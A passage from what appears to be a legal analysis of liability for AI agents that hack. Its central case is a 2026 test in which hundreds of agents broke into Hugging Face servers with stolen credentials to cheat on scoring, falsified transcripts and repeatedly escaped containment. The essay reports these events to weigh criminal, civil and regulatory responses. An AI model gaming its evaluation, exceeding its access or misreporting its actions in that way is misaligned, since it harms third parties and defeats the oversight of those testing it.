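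They think the program's state of mind should still affect how the law responds. Suppose a medical robot gives a patient a fatal drug. It may not have known about the patient's allergy, or it may have known and killed the patient to save the cost of treatment. Even if nobody proposed prosecuting the robot, regulators would want to know which had happened, because the first problem calls for giving the robot better information and the second for changing how it chooses what to do.

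### Did the agents intend to break in?

Ashton's definition of means-end intent fits an agent that breaks into a server to cheat on a test. The table shows how the definition applies to an agent that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

| Condition | Evidence from July 2026 | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The agent intends some further result | It was trying to get a passing score | Some agents risked their own scores to help others cheat |
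| Its action causes the intermediate result | Using stolen credentials and running commands opened the servers | An agent that joined late may have contributed little |
| The action is part of what it does to reach the further result | It was looking for answers or for a way to fool the scorer | Investigators disagree about which, but both were ways to pass |
| The intermediate result is necessary for the further one | It expected to find the information it needed on Hugging Face's servers | It might have passed honestly or cheated in some other way |

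The last condition is the hardest to apply, because "necessary" could mean necessary to the chosen plan or the only way to reach the goal. On the second reading, a burglar who breaks a window doesn't intend to break it if he could have forced the door. But in the plane example, Ashton treats the explosion as necessary to the bomber's plan, without asking whether the bomber could have defrauded the insurer another way. On the first reading, an agent that adopted the plan to attack Hugging Face intended to get into its systems.

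A hacking charge would also require awareness that the access was unauthorised, and Ashton mostly assumes that an agent knows its circumstances. Abbott and Sarch (2019) suggest in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system knows a fact if it reliably behaves as though the fact were practically certain, for instance by saying so when asked and changing its plans when it learns otherwise. The agents that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task come close to meeting this test. Claude Mythos 5 is a more doubtful case because it had concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, and a person who honestly believed that would have a good defence.

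### What the logs can prove

Ashton quotes a trial judge who reminded a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. Prosecutors seem able to do the equivalent with software, because a complete log can show which commands an agent ran, what it had read beforehand and how it reacted when something blocked it.

Those reactions may be the best evidence of intent. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, who also rely on Bratman, say that someone who intends an outcome watches for signs of success or failure and adjusts his behaviour accordingly. If an agent tries to guess a password, then searches for leaked credentials, then looks for a flaw in the login page, it is fairly clearly trying to break in, whatever it writes about its motives.

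The agent's written reasoning is more vivid but less reliable. The model generates this text as it works and can omit whatever actually led to the action. The text can also make an agent look worse than it is, since an agent that thinks it is playing a burglar in an exercise may write like one. Modern language models have no labelled store of intentions to check the text against. Lagioia and Sartor warned that a system might lie about its internal states when honesty would interfere with its goals. Agents in the July test did falsify parts of some transcripts.

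A court would therefore want to compare the agent's reasoning with records it could not alter, such as the victim's server logs. The court might also want experts to rerun the same model in similar conditions, which is possible only if the developer has kept that version. Abbott and Sarch note that keeping old versions and their data may be impractical.

Even conclusive proof of the agent's intent would not show what its owner intended. Ashton suggests that such proof could help indirectly, because an owner who could have checked what the agent was planning would find it harder to plead ignorance. This is a good argument against an operator who ignored a readable plan for three days, but it is weak when the agent forms a plan and carries it out within minutes, because the operator has little time to check it.

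### The case for punishing AI

According to Abbott and Sarch, the best-known defender of punishing AI is the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who has proposed three models of liability. One is ordinary innocent agency, in which a person uses an AI system to commit a crime. Another makes people liable for the natural and probable consequences of what they set in motion. Lagioia and Sartor apply this model to artists who send a program to buy illegal drugs and find that it has bought weapons as well. English law requires more to convict an accomplice. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing another person's further crime is evidence of intending to assist it, but is not enough by itself.

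Innocent agency requires a person with a guilty mind, and the weapons example requires a crime that somebody had planned. OpenAI's test had neither, so the remaining option is Hallevy's most radical model, direct liability. If an AI system meets every element of an offence, he sees "no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability upon it". He relies heavily on the fact that courts already convict companies, which aren't human either. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls him 'the AI "Believer"'.

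Abbott and Sarch test the idea on Hard AI Crimes, their term for cases in which no identifiable person has acted with criminal fault. In one example, two expert programmers write separate parts of a self-driving car's software. The parts interact in a way that neither could reasonably have foreseen, and the car starts deliberately hitting people in striped shirts. The programmers have committed no crime, but it seems wrong to call the car's conduct an accident.

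### Blame and deterrence

Abbott and Sarch answer the objection that a machine can't deserve blame by arguing that criminal blame depends less on a defendant's private feelings than on whether his conduct shows too little regard for interests that the law protects. A company shows too little regard when it learns that its waste is leaking into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. An AI system could do the same if it can take people's interests into account but acts as if they didn't matter.

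Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, objects that AI agents are like psychopaths, who cannot really be punished because they feel no guilt. But courts do punish psychopaths. Lagioia and Sartor point out that the law generally holds people responsible if they understand the facts and the rules, even if they have no moral motivation to obey. The comparison supports holding AI agents responsible more than it supports punishing them, because a psychopath still dislikes prison, while an AI agent may not mind being punished.

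Abbott and Sarch assume that today's AI systems have no feelings or interests. This helps them answer the complaint that punishment would be unfair to the machine, but it also means the machine has nothing to lose. They expect punishment to deter mainly developers, owners and users, who would not want a court to shut down a valuable system, but it would be simpler to threaten those people directly.

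Lagioia and Sartor imagine an agent that does respond to penalties. A trading agent built to maximise profit after fines would avoid insider dealing when the expected fine was larger than the expected gain, but it would have a reason to commit the offence if the fine was too small or it was unlikely to be caught. A developer could instead retrain the agent not to trade on inside information at all, which doesn't require a criminal trial.

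### Assets and identity

An agent can pay a fine only if it owns something. Lagioia and Sartor suggest that owners and users set up a fund for the agent, which its earnings would increase. Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar arrangement in Roman law, which did not recognise slaves as legal persons but let some of them trade with a fund called a *peculium*. If the master had not ordered a transaction, creditors could generally recover from him only up to the value of the fund. A similar limit on liability today would tempt companies to give their most dangerous agents the smallest funds.

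It is also unclear which agent a court would punish. Krook points out that if the punishment applies to one running copy, the user can start another. If it applies to the whole model, it also affects copies that did nothing wrong. Giving each agent an identity number doesn't help much, because a new copy can get a new number.

The Hugging Face case shows how awkward it would be to punish the AI itself. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in its experiments joined the attack. Some of the 700 ran on a model that OpenAI also sells, so withdrawing that model would punish customers whose agents had no part in the attack. Shutting down only the 700 would achieve nothing, because the test was over.

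Krook discusses a proposal for an "algorithmic corporation", which would group a user's agents under one legal entity that could hold money and pay fines. That would give a court a stable defendant, but the defendant would be a kind of company with a human owner, so there would be much less reason for prosecuting the software separately.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that doing so isn't justified. It would require radical legal changes and might encourage people to think that AI systems have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with wider civil liability. Their conclusion is persuasive because nearly all the useful effects of punishing an agent depend on how its developer, owner or user reacts.

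### Legal personality

A court cannot convict an AI agent unless the law treats it as a person in some sense. Lagioia and Sartor distinguish a thin form of legal personality, in which at least one legal rule gives an entity a right or duty, from a thick form with most of the rights and burdens that humans have. Under the thin form, a legislature could in principle give agents only a duty not to hack and a penalty for breaking it.

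In its 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales was cautious about granting AI systems legal personality. Doing so might fill some liability gaps, but it might also shield developers from responsibility and make them less careful. The Commission suggested that present systems may not be advanced enough to justify it and did not recommend a change, though it thought the pace of development made the question worth discussing.

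Some American states have already ruled out treating an AI agent's own goals as the guilty mind, which closes off Hallevy's direct model in their courts. Mukherjee and Chang cite an Idaho statute from 2022, which says that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and a similar Utah provision from 2024. These laws don't appear to prevent an expert witness from telling a jury that an agent was following a plan, if that helps to show what its owner knew.

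### Judging people by what their agents do

Several scholars would judge the people behind an AI agent by its behaviour, without making the agent a defendant. In a 2024 essay, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin described AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". They argued that the law should hold these programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and make the people and companies that use them responsible for meeting those standards. On their view, replacing an employee with software should not reduce the care a firm owes its customers.

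An objective standard avoids the argument about what goes on inside a machine. If a debt collector's software sends threatening letters to the wrong family, a court can ask whether a careful firm would have allowed it. But it is much less useful for an offence that requires actual intention. A court could find that OpenAI's test fell below a reasonable standard and still have no evidence that the company meant to enter Hugging Face's servers.

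Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, "operational agency", a court would treat an AI system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved to work out how much each had contributed. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The graph would help a court trace the copying back through the agents to people's decisions.

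For the July test, the evidence about safety features would be very useful. OpenAI chose to run the models without filters and without a second model to review risky steps, and that choice is evidence of how careful OpenAI was. The agents' pursuit of goals is harder to interpret. OpenAI had trained the research prototype to be persistent, but persistence at solving test problems is different from an intention to attack a stranger. If the logs make it clear that the agents devised the attack themselves, they are weaker evidence that anybody at OpenAI intended it.

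### Agents that follow the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would rather prevent the problem by designing agents to obey the law. According to Krook's summary, they argue that agents can understand legal rules well enough for the law to require them to comply. A law-following agent would refuse to use a stolen password even if it then failed its task.

An AI agent can understand a rule and still break it, as the agents at Hugging Face did. Design can help, since OpenAI's models strayed far less often when the company repeated the test with the safeguards of its public coding product.

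Designers would also have to decide how strictly an agent should follow the rules. Lagioia and Sartor compare agents that can never break a rule with agents that can break one when something else matters more. In their example, a self-driving car can avoid hitting a group of pedestrians only by crossing a solid double line into the opposite lane. Most people would want the car to cross. But an agent that can make exceptions may also make them for bad reasons, so Lagioia and Sartor would allow exceptions only in very limited circumstances. For hacking, a fairly rigid rule against using credentials without permission would probably do little harm.

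Fraud is harder to turn into a rule, because the same false sentence may be a lie or an honest mistake. An agent designed to avoid fraud would need to check whether its plan depended on somebody believing something untrue. Ashton's definitions could be useful here even if no court adopts them, since he wrote them partly for developers who want to stop their systems from planning crimes.

### When an agent hires people

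Krook considers what happens when an agent pays people to do things it can't do itself. A website called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise such jobs. In February 2026 one agent advertised for somebody to meet a man called David outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Some users have called the site a scam, but agents with a payment card could also hire people through ordinary freelance platforms.

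In Krook's main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires freelancers to register a company and organise meetings. The user is shocked when he finds out. The freelancers may not have known about the scheme either, because each saw only a small and apparently ordinary part of it.

In *R v Michael*, a case of innocent agency, the child who gave the baby the poison was innocent, but the court could convict the mother who had planned the death. An AI agent can reverse this pattern. Suppose the hotel owner's agent can't guess the rival's password, so it pays a freelancer to ring the rival's front desk and ask for a new one. The freelancer thinks the account belongs to the client, and the hotel owner thinks the agent is comparing room prices. Only the agent has the whole plan, and a court can't try an AI agent.

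The doctrine can still work when an agent is involved. If the owner had asked for the password, she would be guilty however many freelancers and agents passed her request on to the rival's front desk. The freelancer could also be guilty if he realised what was going on. Under English law, a person who helps with a crime must know the essential facts that make it one, and Krook suggests that deliberately asking no questions might sometimes be enough.

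Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each: the user, the agent, the developer and the hired person. Of the 20 outcomes, the party is clearly liable in one, not liable in nine, and in the other ten liability depends on facts such as what the party knew. These figures overstate the gap, because five of the nine are for the agent itself, which is never liable under present law, and a prosecution needs only one guilty person to succeed. The difficult scenario is the pyramid scheme, in which everyone who could stand trial may be innocent.

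Krook rejects trials for AI agents and would instead create new liabilities for users, developers and hired people. Until then, the hired person may face the greatest legal risk. If the user has hidden his identity, the hired person could be the only human the police can find, and Krook expects the police to have a strong incentive to hold that person responsible. Somebody who accepts £20 to make a phone call may not even know that an AI agent is involved, whereas Rafaela Vasquez knew that she was supervising an experimental car.

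## Which existing laws apply without proof of intent?

An AI agent that trades wheat futures can break the rules on market manipulation in Paris but not in Chicago, even if it places the same orders in both. American law defines the relevant offence by the trader's intent, whereas the main European rule depends on the signals that the orders send to the market. The European kind of rule is easier to apply to an AI agent because nobody has to prove intent. Rules that require reasonable care are easier to apply for the same reason.

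### The same orders in Chicago and Paris

Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders, then cancelling the orders before anyone can accept them. Someone who wants to buy wheat cheaply might offer to sell a lot of it. Other traders see the offers, expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. The spoofer buys from them and withdraws the offers. Congress banned spoofing on American futures markets in 2010 and defined it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

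Michael Coscia was the first person a jury convicted of spoofing under this law. In 2011 he used two programs that placed and cancelled orders within fractions of a second, and he made about $1.4 million in some ten weeks. The programs handled each order, following a strategy Coscia had chosen. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). On one exchange, other traders had filled about 36 per cent of his small orders, which he wanted to trade, but less than 0.1 per cent of his large ones. His programmer testified that the large orders were meant as decoys.

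Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to make as much money as it can from wheat futures without breaking the law. Through trial and error, the agent discovers Coscia's strategy and produces the same pattern of filled and cancelled orders. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended to cancel the orders, and the programmer would truthfully say that he had asked only for lawful profit. The federal futures regulator would have the same problem in a civil case, because under its 2013 guidance, reckless trading is not spoofing. The firm would be in a much worse position if its compliance staff saw the cancellations and left the agent running.

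The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, which expressly mentions algorithmic trading, prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator in Paris could rely on the exchange's records. An annex to the regulation lists the kinds of evidence to look for, such as orders that change the best available price and are withdrawn before they are executed. A firm could defend itself only by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Member states must set the maximum fine for companies at no less than €15 million or 15 per cent of annual turnover.

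Identifying who placed the orders is also fairly easy, because they reach the exchange through a member firm that is responsible for them. Lawyers have more room to dispute who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent does it.

Under the European test, whether an order is misleading still depends partly on whether the trader meant it. If a bank offers to sell wheat and withdraws the offer when it hears of a drought, the offer wasn't misleading, because the bank was willing to sell at the time. With an agent, the regulator would have to infer intention from the pattern of trades, which is reasonable after thousands of cancelled orders but not after two. EU law also requires countries to make manipulation a crime only when the case is serious and somebody acted intentionally, so the firm in Paris might pay a large fine, but probably nobody would go to prison.

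American financial regulators have some rules under which liability depends on the care a firm took. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to have adequate risk controls. Knight's intent had no bearing on whether its controls were adequate.

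### What a hacked company could sue for

No regulator supervises hacking tests as closely as financial regulators supervise trading, so a company that an agent has hacked may have to sue. The table lists its main options.

| Claim | What the hacked company must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed it a duty of care and caused foreseeable damage by taking too little care | Courts restrict claims for purely financial loss |
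| Product liability under the new EU directive | A defective product caused a kind of damage that the directive covers | Only individuals can claim |
| Civil action under the CFAA | The defendant violated the Act and caused a qualifying loss, such as $5,000 within a year | The access must have been intentional |
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to the company and caused it loss | There may be no contract between them |

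### Negligence and the escaped boys

*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), an English case about an escape, closely resembles OpenAI's test. Officers took a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour. The owners of a yacht alleged that the officers went to bed and the boys then slipped away, damaging the yacht as they tried to leave the island. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable if the officers had been careless, because they controlled the boys and anyone could have foreseen that boys escaping from an island would take a boat.

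OpenAI also controlled its agents and tried to confine them. But they could reach almost every computer on the internet, and judges are reluctant to impose a duty owed to everybody. Hugging Face could reply that it was at particular risk, like the yacht moored nearby, because agents had already used strangers' credentials to create material on its site in May.

The company would then have to show that OpenAI took too little care. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it and *L* is the size of the loss. If a test has a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $200,000, so a developer is negligent if it won't spend $100,000 on a precaution that is certain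 to prevent the damage. Each earlier escape is a reason to raise the estimate of *P*.

The evidence against OpenAI is therefore much more useful in a negligence claim than in a prosecution for hacking. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), one complaint dates the agents' takeover of an internal service to 26 June, nine days before OpenAI took the service offline. A jury could find that delay careless without deciding what any employee was thinking. The hotel owner who asked an agent to compare prices would probably also defeat a negligence claim, because an ordinary hotelier would have taken no more care than she did, so her rival would do better to sue the agent's developer.

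Financial loss is a more serious obstacle. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The owners recovered £368 for metal that the power cut damaged in the furnace and the £400 profit they would have made on it, but not the £1,767 profit they lost because they couldn't melt more metal while the power was off. California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2019, when it rejected claims by businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage.

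Hugging Face spent money rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. It might argue that the agents physically altered its machines, as the Court of Appeal said Nicholas Whiteley had altered university disks. That argument would be weaker for files that the agents only copied. If a court accepted it for some losses and not others, compensation would again depend on whether magnetic particles had been altered, which seems a poor way to decide who should pay for a break-in.

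### Product liability

In product liability, a claimant has to show that the product was defective, not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's product liability directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, and AI systems are software. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to learn after release. Victims often can't find out how an AI system failed, but under the directive a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

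The directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. If a neighbour's AI agent got into a woman's computer and wiped her family photographs, she could sue the agent's manufacturer even though she had never bought anything from it. Hugging Face could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves.

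The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so they do not cover the models in the July test. The research prototype that did most of the damage was also never for sale. A law about defective products is better suited to the hotel owner's agent than to an accident in a developer's laboratory.

### The civil side of the CFAA

The CFAA lets a victim sue for compensation and an injunction. The victim has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. Alston & Bird say a hacked company may recover the costs of investigating and repairing the damage, as well as business losses. This would avoid much of the argument about financial loss that makes negligence claims difficult.

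But the Act gives this right only to someone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" of its criminal provisions. A victim such as Hugging Face would therefore have to prove the same mental element as a prosecutor, including intentional access in most cases, though to a lower standard of proof. The CMA gives victims no right to sue.

### Contract

Liability for breaking a contract usually doesn't depend on fault. If a customer promises a website not to enter other users' accounts, entering them breaks the promise, whether the customer does it deliberately or through a badly supervised agent. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face in July 2026, so Hugging Face could conceivably bring a contract claim. However, the agents mostly used other people's credentials, and Hugging Face would have to show that its agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did.

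The two hotels in the example probably have no contract with each other. Contracts are more likely to determine who bears the cost after somebody has paid the victim. A developer might claim against a testing firm that mistakenly connected the agents to the internet, or the hotel owner might claim against the developer. Software companies commonly limit their liability in their standard terms, so a small business could find that it has accepted most of the risk of an agent it doesn't understand.

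### California's ban on blaming the AI

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a discount after his flight. Air Canada denied responsibility for the error. The tribunal in British Columbia interpreted this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument remarkable, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

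California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* and the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that the bill had no urgency clause, so it followed the state's normal rule of taking effect at the start of the next year. It was already law when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers in July.

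The claimant still has to prove everything else. Defendants may bring evidence that they didn't cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame. In *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned that courts might struggle with foreseeability because autonomous systems can behave in ways nobody can predict. The finished law leaves that problem largely unresolved. A developer can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did.

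AB 316 helps claimants least when their claim requires proof of knowledge or intent. It stops a defendant from blaming the software, but the defendant can still deny that any employee knew of an intrusion, and the claimant must still prove that knowledge. Negligence claims require no such proof, so in those cases the new rule could prevent much of the argument about whether an agent's decision broke the chain of causation.

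### What Ohm told the Senate

According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that criminal law had a place, but that hacking laws could sometimes fall short because legislators wrote their intent requirements with human offenders in mind. He pointed instead to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) power over unfair and deceptive business practices. He said the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. This is consistent with his 2010 argument against technology-neutral surveillance statutes, when he also relied on older, more general law as a fallback.

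Ohm also encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Hugging Face would then not have to show that OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable. The best argument for this is that the developer knows most about the danger and profits from the work, while the victim may never have dealt with the developer. Strict liability could discourage useful safety tests, although a developer could avoid paying damages by isolating the tests properly.

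The FTC can act against an unfair practice without showing that the company meant any harm. It must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the agency to pursue a hotel group whose weak security had allegedly let criminals steal payment details from more than 600,000 customers. The court held that Wyndham could have treated its customers unfairly even though it was also a victim of the hackers.

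It is less clear that OpenAI injured consumers. The main victim was a company, and Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached only five customer datasets. The FTC could point to the users whose credentials the agents took, or to injuries that similar tests are likely to cause. It could also bring a deception case if a developer had told customers that its tests were more secure than they were. It would then not have to argue about who the intrusion harmed.

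On the day Ohm testified, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). By mid-October it had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) repeats a report that such investigations can end in civil penalties. For a first unfair practice, though, the FTC can normally only order a company to change its behaviour, and the company can be fined if it disobeys.

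### California sues OpenAI

State officials have moved faster than federal ones. In early August, fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company and then sued it on 16 November.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the Hugging Face attack as "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. It reports that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office complains that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information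 and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had investigated openly and that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found.

Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI committed a hacking offence. He also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld public nuisance liability against manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. By that standard, Bonta may have to prove that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous, which is much easier than proving it knew its agents were inside Hugging Face.

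Bonta wants an injunction, repayment of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, OpenAI would owe $44 million. The court could also count misleading statements. In a 2022 case about pelvic implants, another California court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, counting individual marketing communications as violations.

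### Lawsuits by campaigners

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, did so in San Francisco on 29 September under the same Unfair Competition Law. It seeks an injunction rather than damages, to stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, including through its agents. OpenAI calls the claim "completely without merit".

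LASST has to show that OpenAI harmed LASST itself. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the intrusion instead of doing other work. That may be enough, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed a medical association to sue an insurer over a policy that the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to. OpenAI could argue that explaining AI accidents to regulators is the ordinary work of a group like LASST.

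LASST's claim against OpenAI relies partly on California's hacking statute, which requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly". Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses employees or officers of causing the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. Either will be difficult to prove from what OpenAI has published. LASST also cites AB 316, but that law can't establish knowledge. LASST's argument that OpenAI's practices were unfair is more promising. The Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of the hacking statute in the *Amazon* case may matter less here, because state courts don't have to follow a federal court's interpretation of state law.

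On 12 November, LASST's founder and other lawyers filed a broader case for four campaign groups, including Public Citizen. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants. It lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the police in Philadelphia and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. A prosecutor would need a different offence for almost every incident, each with its own mental element. The campaign groups can present them all as results of the same unfair way of developing AI, but they still have to persuade a court that it is unfair.

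### Is paying for the damage enough?

None of these claims can lead to prison, and they carry less stigma than a conviction. A company can settle a lawsuit without admitting anything, and its shareholders or insurers may bear most of the cost. A manager who takes a foolish risk to meet a deadline may keep his bonus while the company pays the victim.

Financial liability also has little effect on developers who can't pay. In the earlier example, a developer faced a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage, and could prevent it for $100,000. A start-up with assets of $500,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $10,000. A purely self-interested owner would skip the precaution. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer that expected to pay the full $10 million would charge for the risk or refuse to cover the test. The threat of prison might also change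 the owner's mind, but only if he could foresee a conviction.

Civil claims depend on somebody noticing the harm and deciding to sue. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A victim may also have commercial reasons not to sue a large AI developer. Public authorities can act in some of these cases if they have enough information about what happened.

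There is still a strong case for treating an accident mainly as a matter of money and safety. Hugging Face needed its servers rebuilt, and its users needed to know that a similar test wouldn't affect them. A conviction would do little to meet either need. Fines and compensation can also be proportionate to the damage and the carelessness, whereas a jury deciding whether OpenAI intended the intrusion can only convict or acquit. Prosecuting engineers for honest mistakes might also make them less willing to report escapes, and some of the best evidence about these incidents comes from developers' reports.

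That argument is much weaker when somebody knows what an agent is doing and lets it continue. California juries can award punitive damages for consciously disregarding other people's rights or safety, so civil law distinguishes such a person from one who was only careless. But a wealthy developer might still treat those damages as a business expense, whereas a manager could not treat a prison sentence that way.

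## Should offences be rewritten for AI agents?

Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, want AI executives to face possible prison time when their companies' agents hack. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after Hawley chaired the hearing at which Paul Ohm testified. The bill would amend the CFAA so that people and companies that build or run AI agents could be criminally and civilly liable for intrusions.

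Supporters of rewriting offences for AI agents want to close a gap that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, described to Bloomberg. He warned that if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted, it was possible that "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

### What the Hawley–Murphy bill would do

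The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) summarises the bill's main provisions in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could act against operators and developers who commit, or conspire or attempt to commit, hacking offences under the CFAA.

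The role for the states would be a considerable change, because ordinarily only the federal government prosecutes federal crimes. Congress often lets state attorneys general bring civil actions under federal statutes, and that would be the less controversial way to involve them here.

The reference to attempts seems inconsistent with the rest of the bill. A person normally has to intend a crime to attempt it, and nobody can intend to cause damage by accident. A prosecutor could charge someone with attempted hacking if they ordered an agent to break into a bank and the agent failed, but existing law already allows that charge.

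### Whose recklessness does the operator clause require?

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) gives a wording of the operator clause in which "recklessly" describes what the agent does. In 葉's version, the operator must also know that the agent will behave this way. Hawley has put the fault on people, saying, according to Roll Call, that the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

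These are three different offences, and they produce different results.

| Whose fault counts | What the prosecution would have to prove | OpenAI's July test | The hotel owner comparing room prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | The operator knew it was running an agent, and the agent recklessly caused damage or loss | A conviction is possible, because many agents recognised that the attack was wrong | She could be guilty although she had no reason to expect a break-in |
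| The operator's, through knowledge of what the agent will do | The operator knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss | No conviction on the facts published so far | Not guilty |
| The operator's, through recklessness in running the agent | The operator saw an unreasonable risk of damage or loss and took it | It depends on what particular employees knew when testing resumed on 7 July | Not guilty if the risk never occurred to her |

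If the agent's recklessness counts, a jury would have to decide whether software consciously disregarded a risk. Ashton's definitions of intent for algorithms might help an expert witness, but no court has adopted them. The test could also perversely give operators of confused agents a defence that operators of agents that understood their situation would lack. Claude Mythos 5, for example, published its malicious package after concluding that the internet was simulated, so it arguably saw no risk to anyone real, and its operator would then have a defence.

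A court might avoid this by reading "knowingly" more widely. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), a worker had given his employer identity cards with numbers that belonged to other people. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" used another person's means of identification, and the Supreme Court held that he could be convicted only if he knew the numbers were somebody else's. Judges who read the operator clause the same way would require the operator to know what the agent was going to do. That would protect the hotel owner, but it would also protect nearly everyone else, including a company that had seen its agents escape twice and done nothing to prevent another escape.

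An offence of reckless deployment is the most sensible rewrite and the easiest to draft. Congress could punish a person who runs an agent while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will enter or damage computers without authorisation. The offence would then have only one mental element, the recklessness of the person running the agent.

### What counts as a reasonable safeguard?

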